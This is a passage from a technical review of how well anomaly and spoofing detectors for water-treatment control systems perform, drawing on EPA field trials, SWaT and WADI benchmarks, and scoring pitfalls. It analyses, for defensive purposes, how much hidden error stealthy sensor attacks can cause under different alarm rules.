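| A | 0.16 | 72% | 65% |
| B | 0.20 | 38% | 41% |
| D | 0.38 | 63% | 39% |
| E | 0.10 | 73% | 76% |
| F | 3.56 | 87% | 7% |
| G | 0.35 | 86% | 48% |
| All | 0.92 | 70% | 22% |

The same software raised a false alert about every ten days at station E and every seven hours at station F, where the water changed often and the sensors had many faults. Together, the five systems averaged 0.91 false alerts a day per station, detected 62% of events, and were correct in 20% of their alerts. The EPA warns against ranking the systems on these counts because each developer chose a different balance between false alerts and missed events. Three of the systems also covered only some of the stations. The EPA deliberately asked for stations with complicated water quality, so the figures are probably worse than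 a typical utility would see.

The 20% figure also depends on the simulated events, as the EPA points out. Without them, CANARY would have had 4 correct alerts from the 13 real anomalies and the same 1,447 false ones, so 99.7% of its alerts would have been false instead of 78%. The 99.7% figure is somewhat too high, because the EPA believes it missed some real anomalies in the recordings.

At station B, lowering the alert threshold for BlueBox, one of the other systems, raised detection from 72% to 83% of events. False alerts fell from 0.64 to 0.58 a week because the lower threshold merged neighbouring alerts into longer ones. The number of false alarms can therefore fall while the time spent in alarm increases.

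Normal changes in the water caused 70% of the false alerts, often because a pump or valve had switched a station to water from a different source. Sensor faults caused 22%. An alert for a sensor fault is false when the goal is to find contamination, since the water is fine, but a system that looks for false readings would be right to raise it. For such a system, an alert for a real change in the water would be a false alarm. The EPA's rates therefore show how often unusual data occur in a real network, but they do not directly estimate how often a spoofing detector would raise false alarms.

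#### CANARY in service at Cincinnati

EPA's *Water Security Initiative* (2014) evaluated CANARY at 15 stations in Cincinnati's pipe network from January 2008 to June 2010. Staff received 1,977 alerts, of which 61 (3.1%) came from real changes in the water, such as those caused by main breaks or unusual pumping. The system's main purpose was to detect contamination, and none occurred, so by that measure every alert was false.

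This is roughly one false alert per station per week. If CANARY had checked each station every five minutes, that would be one false alert in about 2,000 checks, a false-positive rate of 0.05%. A detector could therefore have a false-positive rate a hundred times lower than Chen and colleagues' first limit and still have 97% of its alerts be false.

Software bugs and wrong settings caused about a third of the alerts. The EPA later ran the recorded data through the final version of CANARY, with corrected settings. This version ignored data just after a sensor's calibration and, at some stations, used pump and valve data to recognise routine changes. False alerts fell by 60%, from 1,916 to 770, but correct ones also fell, from 61 to 39. The share of alerts that were correct rose only from 3.1% to 4.8%. One station, which could receive water from two treatment plants and several tanks, still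 had 142 false alerts and no correct ones.

The Cincinnati utility kept investigating alerts even though more than 90% of them were false throughout. With the final settings, all the stations together produced an average of 15 alerts a month over the last six months, more than the utility had expected but a number it considered sustainable. By then each investigation took less than 15 minutes on average, so staff spent under four hours a month on them. The EPA warns that too many false alerts can make staff lose confidence in a system and stop investigating. At Cincinnati, the workload seems to have mattered more than the share of false alerts.

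Spoofing alarms might take longer to check, since someone may have to visit the tank and measure the water by hand. In the EPA's drills, a full investigation with a site visit took between two and just over three hours. Fifteen such investigations a month would take 30 to 48 hours.

#### A recent field figure

*AquaFusionNet* (2025), a system that combines images with sensor readings to detect contaminated water, reports a "false positive rate" of 2.3% at water depots and river intakes. It uses the term for the share of high-risk alerts that laboratory tests did not confirm, whereas the term usually means the share of clean samples that trigger an alert. The comparable figure for Cincinnati is 97%, but the two figures don't show how much better the newer system is, because contamination is probably much more common in river water than in treated drinking water. A higher base rate lowers the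 share of alarms that are false even if the detector is no better. A fair comparison would need the number of false alerts per day of clean water, which the 2.3% figure doesn't measure.

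## Scores on recorded attacks

Water utilities can measure false alarms, but they have almost no known cases of spoofing to test detection on. Researchers instead compare detectors on recordings from testbeds and simulators, where they carried out the attacks themselves and noted when each one started and ended.

### The recordings

The most widely used recording comes from SWaT. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017) describes seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks. *Beyond Sharing* (2023) gives 495,000 rows for the normal days and 449,919 for the attack days, with an attack in progress in 11.98% of the attack-day rows.

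WADI, the water-distribution testbed, ran normally for 14 days and under attack for two. In *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report that the dataset has 127 channels and that attacks occur in about 6% of the test data.

The BATADAL data come from a simulated network, with 43 signals recorded once an hour. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues describe a year of normal data, six months with seven attacks, and three months with seven more. Each attack lasts between 24 and 110 hours, so BATADAL tests detection over days rather than minutes.

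The HAI dataset comes from a South Korean testbed that links a boiler, a turbine and a small water-treatment unit through a simulated power plant, so only part of the testbed resembles a water-treatment plant.

Many of the recorded attacks involve no false readings. In Inoue and colleagues' list of the SWaT attacks, 17 changed only readings, 11 only switched or blocked pumps and valves, and 8 did both. Every reading was true during the 11 attacks on equipment alone, so catching them is closer to early warning than to detecting spoofing. A single score on SWaT combines results from both tasks.

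### Precision, recall and F1

Most papers summarise a detector with three numbers:

precision = attack checks flagged ÷ all checks flagged

recall = attack checks flagged ÷ all attack checks

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. Suppose the example tank's detector makes 200 checks, one every 30 seconds. Someone spoofs the level reading for 30 checks and later for another 10. The detector flags the last six checks of the long attack, none of the short one, and four isolated checks during normal operation. Six of the 10 flagged checks were during an attack, so precision is 0.60. The detector flagged six of the 40 attack checks, so recall is 0.15. F1 is 0.24.

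Precision, recall and F1 are all computed moment by moment, so long attacks dominate them. SWaT's ten-hour attack takes up about two-thirds of all the attack rows. A detector that flagged every row of that attack and no others would have perfect precision, a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of nearly 0.8, despite missing 35 of the 36 attacks. A detector that always raises an alarm has an F1 of 0.21 on SWaT.

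An F1 score near 0.8 can obscure a lot about how a method performs, as Inoue and colleagues' comparison shows. They trained a neural network to estimate how probable each new row is, given the rows before it, and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data and flags whatever falls outside. The network scored 0.803 and took two weeks to train, while the support vector machine scored 0.796 and took half an hour. They also published the share of each attack that each method flagged. The table counts the attacks for which a method's share was at least a tenth.

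| What the attack changed | Attacks | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank-level readings only | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Other readings only | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Pumps or valves only | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment and a tank-level reading | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment and another reading | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 36 | 13 | 16 |

The network caught every attack that falsified a flow, pressure or chemical reading but none of the 13 that falsified a tank level. A likely cause is that it predicts each level from earlier levels, which were also false. For operators worried about overflowing tanks, these results by type of reading matter far more than the F1 score.

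### Point adjustment

Many papers change the detector's output before scoring it. If the detector flags at least one moment of an attack, point adjustment treats every moment of that attack as flagged. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends this for water and chemical plants because operators care much more about whether they learn of an anomaly than about how many moments exceed the threshold. That is reasonable up to a point, but false alarms are still counted one moment at a time, while a single lucky hit can add thousands of correct moments to the score.

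| Example detector | Attack checks credited | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As flagged | 6 of 40 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| After point adjustment | 30 of 40 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The detector is the same in both rows. Its first alarm came 12 minutes into the attack, late enough for the water in a filling tank to have risen 12 cm. The adjusted F1 would still be 0.81 if the detector had flagged the first check instead, because detection delay does not affect that score.

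On SWaT, adjustment inflates scores so much that random guessing can reach an F1 of about 0.97. A detector that ignored the data and flagged one row in 200 at random would raise about 1,980 false alarms in the 396,000 normal rows. It would be almost certain to flag at least one row of the ten-hour attack, and it would have a 92% chance of doing so for an attack of eight and a half minutes, the average length of the others. After adjustment, its recall would be about 0.97 and its precision about 0.96.

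*An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), by Garg and colleagues, reports that a random detector got point-adjusted F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.85 on three recordings from spacecraft and servers. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random scores can produce a near-perfect adjusted F1, as Lyu recounts in *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026). The 2025 paper on *DARTs*, a neural network tested on SWaT and WADI, still reports every result with point adjustment. The best adjusted score that Yugay and colleagues obtained on SWaT, 0.97, is no better than random flagging would get.

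### Scores that count attacks or reward speed

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of scoring methods, describes several fixes. A delay limit gives credit only if the first alarm comes within a set number of steps after the attack starts. A minimum-share rule counts the whole attack as detected only if the detector flagged enough of it, such as half. A latency-aware score credits only the moments after the first correct alarm. The composite score combines ordinary precision with the share of attacks caught, so long and short attacks count equally toward recall.

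BATADAL's organisers used their own score. Half of it is the share of each attack's duration remaining when the alarm sounds, averaged over all attacks, with missed attacks counted as zero. The other half is the average of recall and the share of checks during normal operation that raise no alarm.

The next table gives these scores for the example detector and for a second detector that differs only in flagging the first six checks of the long attack instead of the last six.

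| Score | Alarm 12 minutes late | Immediate alarm |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| F1, point-adjusted | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Adjusted, at least half the attack flagged | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Composite | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Adjusted, five-check delay limit | 0 | 0.81 |
| Latency-aware | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| One event per attack, five-check limit | 0 | 0.29 |
| BATADAL | 0.33 | 0.53 |

Only the last four scores distinguish a prompt alarm from a late one. The event score is the harshest of them because it counts each attack and each isolated false alarm as one event. Yugay and colleagues count events the same way in their strictest measure.

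The BATADAL score also has a weakness, because an alarm that never stops gets 0.75, with full marks for speed and half marks for classification. In Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' test, four of the six existing detectors scored below that, and the other two scored 0.776 and 0.784. The researchers' own system, built with Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.927.

Newer benchmarks tend to avoid a single threshold. TSB-AD, a collection of more than a thousand recordings from many fields, uses VUS-PR, which averages precision over all thresholds and over a range of margins around each attack, so that an alarm slightly before or after an attack still earns partial credit. Affiliation F1, another recent score, measures how close in time the alarms are to the attacks. Random alarms scattered across a recording are always fairly close to an attack, so guessing can score well. For the second half of SWaT's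 attack recording, *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* reports an affiliation F1 of 69 out of 100 for random guessing and 12 for a convolutional neural network. On VUS-PR, guessing scored 20 and the same network 82.

Lyu tested how often a random detector scores within 90% of the best real one. With a single attempt, it did so on at most 11% of recordings under affiliation F1 and at most 2% under the scores based on precision and recall. When Lyu kept the best of 41 attempts, the affiliation F1 figure rose to 98%, while the figures for the precision and recall scores barely changed on all but one benchmark. None of the recordings came from a water plant, but the same concern applies to any paper that trains a network from several random starting points and reports the best result.

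### Results from 2025 and 2026 without point adjustment

Lee and colleagues compared twelve neural networks on ordinary F1, taking some of the figures from an earlier paper. Their own network, which shares information between sensors according to the plant's flow diagram, scored highest, with 0.823 on SWaT and 0.649 on WADI. The runner-up scored 0.809 and 0.573. The 0.014 gap on SWaT is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of either network, so their network is clearly better only on WADI. Nearly all the networks had a recall between 0.57 and 0.72 on SWaT, which is about what they would get by detecting only the ten-hour attack. They may differ mostly in how cleanly they flag that attack.

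Two other papers report higher figures on SWaT. *PhaseNet++* (Bommireddy, Bandaru and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.910 with a network that checks whether sensors rise and fall with their usual timing. It scores 60-second windows instead of single rows, and counts a window as an attack if any second in it belongs to one. Attacks made up 21% of its test windows, compared with 12% of the rows in the usual recording, which raises precision even if the detector is no better. *CAAD* (2026) reports 0.952.

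These papers also report very different scores for the same older methods. The table lists F1 scores on SWaT without point adjustment. The first column holds figures that Bommireddy and colleagues copied from an earlier paper on the network GDN.

| Method | GDN paper | Lee and colleagues | *CAAD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.79 | – | 0.26 |
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.73 | – |
| MAD-GAN | 0.77 | 0.72 | – |
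| TranAD | – | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The score for principal component analysis, a linear method that learns which sensors vary together, fell by two-thirds between two papers that used the same testbed. In *CAAD*, three neural networks scored between 0.04 and 0.08, below the 0.21 that a permanent alarm would score. A search for the best threshold would have given each network at least 0.21, so *CAAD* evidently set thresholds for competing methods by a different rule from Lee and colleagues, which probably explains part of its lead over those methods.

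### Simple models against neural networks

Comparisons within a single paper are more trustworthy than comparisons across papers, and several of them favour simple methods. *Position* (2024) found that principal component analysis beat more elaborate neural networks on SWaT, on WADI and on a set of server recordings. Alves, Martins and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* that principal component analysis was comparable to a well-known deep network on the server data, and better without point adjustment. On BATADAL, it was the best of the six existing detectors that Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues tested, narrowly ahead of an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce normal data) and well ahead of a neural forecaster. On the multi-sensor recordings in TSB-AD, a version of Yugay and colleagues' linear regression ranked first.

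*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm* reports less favourable results. On WADI, principal component analysis had a VUS-PR of 29, while four common networks scored between 35 and 42. Newer designs did not reliably improve on those networks. CATCH, the neural network that did best on SWaT in Yugay and colleagues' test with a delay limit, scored 14 on the later SWaT data, worse than random guessing.

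That comparison also included decision trees trained to recognise attacks. The researchers trained them using the labelled attacks in the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half. On WADI, an ensemble of randomised trees scored 74 and boosted trees 50, both far above the networks trained only on normal data. On SWaT, boosted trees scored 64, below principal component analysis at 77. A real plant seldom has a dozen labelled attacks to learn from, and attacks by the same research team on the same equipment are probably more alike than those of a real intruder. None of these comparisons tested boosted trees that predict readings, as Chen and colleagues' detector does.

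### Thresholds chosen with knowledge of the attacks

Most of the F1 scores above depend on a threshold that no operator could have chosen in advance. *Beyond Sharing* tries every possible threshold on the attack recording and keeps the one with the highest F1. Lee and colleagues use a grid search for the same purpose, and Yugay and colleagues try all values.

Choosing the threshold that scores best on the attack recording can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose two detectors watch the example tank, each with a limit of 5 mm set from normal data. During an attack, detector A's residuals are always 4 mm, and its normal residuals never exceed 3.5 mm. Detector B's residuals are 8 mm on 60% of the attack checks and below 2 mm otherwise. In service, A catches nothing and B has a recall of 0.6, so their F1 scores are 0 and 0.75. A researcher who searches for the best threshold would find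 3.8 mm for A and report a perfect 1.0, while B would stay at 0.75. The resulting score is a useful measure of how well the residuals separate attacks from normal operation, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have found the right limit beforehand. Finding that limit is often the harder part when normal operation changes between the two recordings, as it did for most detectors on SWaT.

The BATADAL results show the same effect with real detectors. The neural forecaster nearly matched principal component analysis on average precision, which needs no threshold (0.68 against 0.71). With thresholds set from normal data, the forecaster's F1 was 0.31, against 0.50 for principal component analysis.

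Other settings can also depend on knowledge of the attacks. Inoue and colleagues tried 4,204 combinations of settings for the support vector machine and kept the one that did best on the attacks. They also rescaled the attack data by its own average and spread, which an operator would know only after the four days were over. F1 was between 0.2 and 0.3 when the scaling came from normal operation instead. They noted that the neural network would have been a much worse detector if they had used held-out normal data to decide when to stop training.

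Bommireddy and colleagues, who set their threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on normal data, say that published SWaT scores cannot be compared because papers differ in whether they score single moments or windows, how they set the threshold, and whether they use point adjustment. Papers also differ in which channels they include. The 2022 paper on fluid-handling plants, for example, removed a chemical sensor and a pump from SWaT before scoring. Leaving out troublesome channels makes the test easier.

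## Spoofed readings that stay inside the threshold

Researchers recorded the attacks behind the scores above without adapting them to any particular detector. An attacker who knows the threshold can keep every false reading close enough to its prediction that no alarm sounds, so the detection rate against this attacker is zero. Lowering the threshold does not raise the rate, because the attacker can stay closer to the predictions, but it does limit the harm. With a 5 mm threshold on each residual, a hidden error in the example tank can grow until the tank overflows. With a 2 mm threshold, the water stops at 1.0 m, as calculated below.

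Urbina and colleagues therefore replace the detection rate with the largest deviation that an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time. They plot it against the average time between false alarms, with one point for each threshold. The better of two detectors allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. A longer version of the work, *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016), explains that the measure needs both quantities because a rule could avoid all false alarms by never raising an alarm, or catch every attack by always raising one.

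The measure assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the model, the alarm rule and the threshold. Murguia and Ruths point out that an attacker facing CUSUM must also know the current value of the running sum, which the plant does not send over its network. Known attackers have been much cruder. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* describes an incident at a Norwegian dam in which the intruders tried to enter a setting of 999%. The measure gives an upper limit on the damage that can go unnoticed, and most real attacks would probably fall well short of it.

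### How much error each rule lets through

The mass balance predicts from the latest reading, so each residual shows only how much the gap between the water and the reading has grown since the last prediction. The total hidden error is the sum of these residuals. If no single residual may exceed the threshold, then after *n* checks

hidden error ≤ *n* × threshold

CUSUM adds the size of each residual and subtracts the allowance, so the running sum is never smaller than the total error minus *n* allowances. If no alarm has sounded, the sum is at most the threshold, and therefore

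hidden error ≤ threshold + *n* × allowance

An attacker who wants to avoid a CUSUM alarm can use up the threshold only once, however long the spoofing lasts. Over a long attack, the spoofed readings can therefore differ from the model's predictions by an average of only about the CUSUM allowance per check, whereas a rule that tests each reading separately allows a difference as large as its full threshold every time.

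The table applies both limits to the example tank, with a check every 30 seconds and a fill that starts at the low mark. The last column gives the highest level the water can reach before the reading gets to 0.8 m and the inlet closes.

| Alarm rule | Hidden error possible after 60 checks | Highest water level |
|---|---|---|
| Single residual, limit 5 mm | 300 mm | Overflow |
| Single residual, limit 2.5 mm | 150 mm | 1.10 m (the rim) |
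| Single residual, limit 2 mm | 120 mm | 1.00 m |
| CUSUM, allowance 2 mm, threshold 15 mm | 135 mm | 1.025 m |
| CUSUM, allowance 2 mm, threshold 30 mm | 150 mm | 1.05 m |
| CUSUM, allowance 2 mm, threshold 60 mm | 180 mm | 1.10 m (the rim) |

A tight limit on single residuals protects the tank as well as CUSUM does, but it raises many more false alarms. If normal errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mm, a 2 mm limit raises a false alarm about every 11 minutes and a 2.5 mm limit about every 40. The same errors would almost never bring the CUSUM total to 30 mm.

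CUSUM limits how fast the hidden error grows, but on a tank it does not limit its total size. With the 30 mm threshold, the water peaks at 1.05 m on the first fill. If the error kept growing while the tank drained and filled again, the water would reach the rim about 110 minutes after the spoofing began. Someone who checked the level by hand every hour would find the error before then.

Murguia and Ruths prove that the total is bounded when a process settles by itself, as a warm tank cools back to room temperature, because old errors then fade. For such processes they compared CUSUM with a rule that tests each squared Mahalanobis distance separately, at the same false-alarm rate. In the long run, the limit on hidden error under the memoryless rule is larger by a factor of

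√(memoryless threshold ÷ CUSUM allowance)

With two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, the factor is between 1.5 and 2.1. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, it was only 1.28 because they chose an allowance of 6, twice the minimum. Cutting the allowance to 3.15 would raise the factor to about 1.8, but the threshold would have to triple, from 4.1 to 12.3, to keep false alarms at 2%. The effect of the higher threshold fades in a process that settles, but in a tank it remains as an error in the level.

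### The tank experiment

Urbina and colleagues tested both rules on the SWaT tank that has the same marks as the example tank. They estimated the time between false alarms from eight hours of normal operation, then measured the largest hidden error over 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. A spill required an error of more than 0.3 m, the distance from the high mark to the rim.

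The rule without memory allowed overflow except at very small thresholds, which caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented overflow at a threshold that gave about 170 minutes between false alarms. That figure is based on only about three false alarms in the eight hours, so the true interval could easily be twice or half as long.

The published CUSUM allowance of 0.002, apparently in metres, does not fit the rest of the experiment. If the detector checked at every one-second step of the model, it would let 4.8 m of hidden error build up over 40 minutes in a tank 1.1 m deep. Either the detector checked less often or the allowance was in other units. With a check every half-minute, as in the example tank, the same allowance lets through only 16 cm in 40 minutes, plus the threshold, which is consistent with the reported result. The comparison between the two rules agrees with the formulas, but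 an engineer should not copy the settings to another plant.

### The acidity experiment

The second experiment kept CUSUM and compared three models of SWaT's acid dosing, one linear and two nonlinear. The nonlinear models, called wavelet networks, add up many small wave-shaped functions of past data. The experiment compared how long a hidden attack would need under each model to push the water below pH 5, the level below which it damages the plant's membranes, pipes and probes.

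An attacker needed more than five minutes against the larger nonlinear model, but less than three against the linear model and the smaller nonlinear model. The larger model allowed the least change per minute at every false-alarm setting, but it could not keep the water above pH 5 indefinitely.

These results are less useful in practice than the ones for the tank. The published curves cover only detectors that raised a false alarm about every two minutes or more often, which no operator could work with. A higher threshold would allow the pH to fall faster. Two extra minutes would help only if something stopped the acid pump automatically, since staff could hardly investigate an alarm in that time.

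### Recordings from a working utility

For the third experiment, Urbina and colleagues recorded more than 200 gigabytes of control traffic at a large American water utility with over 100 controllers. They calculated false values that would stay hidden for ten minutes and compared them with the recorded signals, without attacking the utility. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the rule without memory.

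They then found 4,310 pairs of significantly correlated signals. Under both alarm rules, a model that predicted a signal from its own past and from a correlated partner allowed less hidden error than a model of the signal alone. This result assumes that the attacker falsifies only one of the two signals. The pair they chose also had a correlation of 0.9996, among the highest in the data, so the two sensors were nearly duplicates and a typical pair would help less.

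The evidence from a working utility is strongest on false alarms because the recordings contain ordinary disturbances that a testbed lacks. In these recordings, the time between false alarms was at most about 17 minutes for a single signal.

Urbina and colleagues also simulated a power grid, where they could falsify commands without damaging equipment. False commands were harder to hide than false readings, because their effect depends partly on what customers do next. A controller that kept correcting for as long as an error lasted eventually returned the grid to its normal frequency after false commands. It did not protect against false readings, because it was then correcting towards the wrong value.

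### When no residual appears

All the limits above depend on a false reading leaving some residual, however small. If an attacker falsifies every sensor and controls all the equipment, the readings can match the predictions exactly while the plant does something else. No threshold can detect this, because the detector receives no true measurements.

The longer report by Urbina and colleagues sets out which parts of a control loop must be trustworthy for detection to be possible.

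| Trustworthy parts | Can an attack on the other parts leave a trace? |
|---|---|
| Any two of sensors, controller and equipment | Yes |
| Sensors only | Yes, unless the change in the plant affects no sensor |
| Equipment only | Not necessarily, since false readings can make wrong commands look right |
| Controller only | Not necessarily, since both readings and equipment can be false |

A spoofed reading may leave a trace that stays below the threshold and so raises no alarm. The table also depends on where the detector gets its data, because a compromised controller can send normal-looking values to the control room while sending different commands to the pumps. Urbina and colleagues therefore recommend also monitoring the network between the controllers and the field equipment, where the original signals pass.

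Hiding an attack completely also requires an accurate model of the plant. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks* analyses this case for fluoride dosing, using a model fitted to data from a Malaysian treatment plant. If the model used to falsify the readings is wrong by a certain percentage, the residual is that percentage of the real change in the water. For example, if the fluoride concentration changes by 20% and the attacker's model is 5% off, the readings differ from normal by 1%. If the engineers have set the threshold at 1.5% because of sensor noise, no alarm sounds.

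The study ran 10,201 simulations, varying the size of the change and the error in the attacker's model, which went up to 10% in either direction. Detection became more likely as either grew. CUSUM caught some attacks with small model errors that the pattern-based detector PASAD missed, but it detected some attacks and missed others under nearly the same conditions. CUSUM also needed a new allowance for each noise level, while PASAD needed only a new threshold. The simulations used a single fixed sequence of random noise, and the model error was one overall scaling factor, so they give little idea of how detectable a real attacker's more complicated mistakes would be. A noisier sensor clearly leaves more room for hidden error, so replacing one can improve security as well as control.

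### Sensors that the attacker does not control

An independent measurement is the most direct remedy. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) shows that the error from a hidden attack stays bounded if the untouched sensors alone can determine the plant's state. The example tank does not meet this condition with a single level sensor, because its flow meters alone cannot determine the level.

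With a second level sensor, an alarm can sound whenever the two readings differ by more than 20 mm. If one reading is true, the other can't be wrong by more than about 20 mm without triggering the alarm, however long the attack lasts. The second sensor needs its own wiring and should not report through the same controller, or one intruder could falsify both readings.

When only some sensors are secure, the detector can run a separate model on those alone, as *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) does. An attacker who knows the main detector's threshold can keep spoofed readings within it but cannot alter the secure sensors' readings.

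Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, find the constant sensor error that is hardest to detect among all those that would do a given amount of harm, then choose the detector settings that make it easiest to detect. They measure detectability as half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the average residual during the attack and the normal average of zero. At the first moment of an attack, the best choice is the standard Kalman filter, whichever sensors are false. This filter corrects each prediction by a share of the latest residual, chosen to minimise the average error. Other settings do better at later moments, but they depend on which sensors might be compromised and what harm matters most. The method was demonstrated on a thermal system.

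### Finding patterns in small residuals

Hidden errors that push the water steadily in one direction produce residuals that mostly have the same sign, even if none is large. If healthy residuals are independent and centred on zero, ten in a row will all have the same sign about once in 512 sequences. The hidden errors in the tank would keep the same sign for more than 100 checks in a single fill.

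*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) supplements an ordinary threshold or CUSUM with tests for errors that favour one sign. To stay hidden, an attacker must then alternate between positive and negative errors, whose effects on a tank's level largely cancel. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) keeps a running sum of the signs and found that attacks hidden from CUSUM still left detectable traces. These tests need no new hardware, but ordinary model errors can also favour one sign. If a flow meter reads slightly high whenever the tank fills, the sign test may raise an alarm when there is no attack.

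Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, compare the average, spread and correlations of the last 60 residuals with their normal values. On one slow attack on a SWaT water level, their detector raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, versus 88 seconds for the neural network TranAD. The attack was already in the recording, so nobody had tailored it to their threshold. The result does not establish a limit on the error an attacker could hide.

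### Watermarks and sensor noise

Residual tests can also miss replayed recordings of earlier, normal readings, which can look plausible after the plant has changed. In physical watermarking, the controller adds small random changes to its commands, and the detector checks whether the readings respond. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) explains that old measurements fail this test because they do not reflect the current command.

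In the example tank, the controller could stop the outlet pump for 30 seconds at random moments during a fill. The true level would then rise by 7.5 mm in that time instead of 5 mm, and a replayed recording would contain the extra rise only by chance. One such test can barely be told apart from jitter, so the detector would have to combine many. Each test also interrupts the supply and wears the pump. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, treat this as a trade-off between control quality and detection, and give a method that finds the best watermark while still learning how the plant behaves.

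In a testbed trial reported in *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems. From Theory to Testbeds and Validation* (2017), the detector caught replayed readings only with a watermark. The watermark gave much weaker protection against an attacker who had learned how the plant responds to commands, because that person can in theory produce the expected response. Changing the watermark's pattern over time improved the chances of detection only slightly.

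Small manufacturing differences also give each sensor its own noise. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) trained a classifier to recognise individual sensors from this noise. They tested 44 sensors, including those in SWaT and WADI, using 120 seconds of readings for each decision. Accuracy was 90% for SWaT's three ultrasonic level sensors, 96% for its flow meters and 99% for two radar level sensors in WADI. The level sensors' noise patterns remained recognisable over six months.

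False readings that stay within every threshold may still have the wrong noise, so checking the noise can catch attacks that residuals miss. But if one decision in ten were wrong, a sensor checked every two minutes would raise about 70 false alarms a day. The check may also be hard to use on the example tank, which is nearly always filling or draining, because the researchers collected level-sensor noise only while the water was still.

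A recording of earlier readings contains the sensor's genuine noise, and a capable attacker could learn to imitate that noise. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa acknowledge both problems and propose a further test, in which the system sends a challenge and checks the sensor's response.

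## Warning before a sensor leaves its safe range

Every detector described so far makes a prediction, waits for the reading and compares the two. An early-warning system instead forecasts a value and raises an alarm if the forecast lies outside the safe range, without waiting for the reading.

### Lead time, detection delay and prediction horizon

In earlier examples, the water in the tank rose one centimetre a minute. SWaT's tanks fill faster, so from here on the water rises 0.5 mm a second, or three centimetres a minute. It takes ten minutes to get from the high mark at 0.8 m to the rim at 1.1 m.

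Suppose the level reading freezes at 0.600 m during a fill. One system compares readings with predictions every 30 seconds, with a limit of 5 mm on the difference. Another forecasts the level two minutes ahead, starting from a level calculated from the flow meters instead of the frozen reading.

| Time | Water level | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 0.600 m | The level reading freezes |
| 12:00:30 | 0.615 m | The residual is −15 mm and the detector raises an alarm |
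| 12:06:40 | 0.800 m | The inlet valve should close but stays open |
| 12:14:40 | 1.040 m | The two-minute forecast reaches the rim and the system gives an early warning |
| 12:16:40 | 1.100 m | The tank overflows |

The detection delay, from the freeze to the first alarm, is 30 seconds, and the lead time, from the early warning to the overflow, is two minutes. Engineers choose the prediction horizon, which here is 30 seconds for the detector and two minutes for the forecast.

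With a perfect forecast and constant flows, the lead time equals the horizon. In practice it is often shorter. A system that makes a forecast every 30 seconds can give its warning up to 30 seconds late, and operators who wait for a second warning lose another 30. The lead time can also be shorter because the problem starts close to the limit. If someone opens the inlet by mistake when the water is at 1.07 m, the water will reach the rim in one minute, so no model can give more than a minute's notice.

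The detector raised its alarm 16 minutes before the overflow, far earlier than the warning, but only because the reading was false. If the inlet valve had jammed open instead, every reading would have been accurate, and a detector that predicts the level from the flow meters would not have raised an alarm.

### The live test on SWaT

Chen and colleagues tested early warning on the working SWaT plant. Their models forecast tank levels 30 seconds ahead, and the system gave a warning if a forecast left the tank's normal range. They then attacked the plant with false pump and valve commands from an earlier study. They targeted one tank at a time, ten times each, and counted a success if a warning came at any point before the level left its range.

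The test covered only the three tanks. An attack can push flow or pressure into an unsafe state very quickly, and Chen and colleagues thought such cases need a more immediate response than a warning.

Boosted trees with 90 minutes of training warned before all 30 times a sensor left its safe range. So did trees trained with active learning, which selects the new examples most likely to improve the model. Linear models failed however they were trained, and so did trees with 40 minutes of training and no active learning, because more than 5% of their warnings were false.

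The test recorded whether a warning came before the sensor left its safe range, but not how long before, so a warning one second ahead counted the same as one 30 seconds ahead. Since the models predict only 30 seconds ahead, an accurate forecast could not have given much more notice than that.

The usefulness of a 30-second warning depends on where the limits were. If they had been as far above the normal levels as the example tank's rim, a false warning at the high mark would have required a 30-second forecast to be wrong by 285 mm. The weaker models' errors were probably much smaller than that, so their false warnings suggest that the limits were close to the tanks' normal levels. In that case, a tank would still have been several minutes from overflowing when it crossed its limit, and the warning would have come well over 30 seconds before an overflow.

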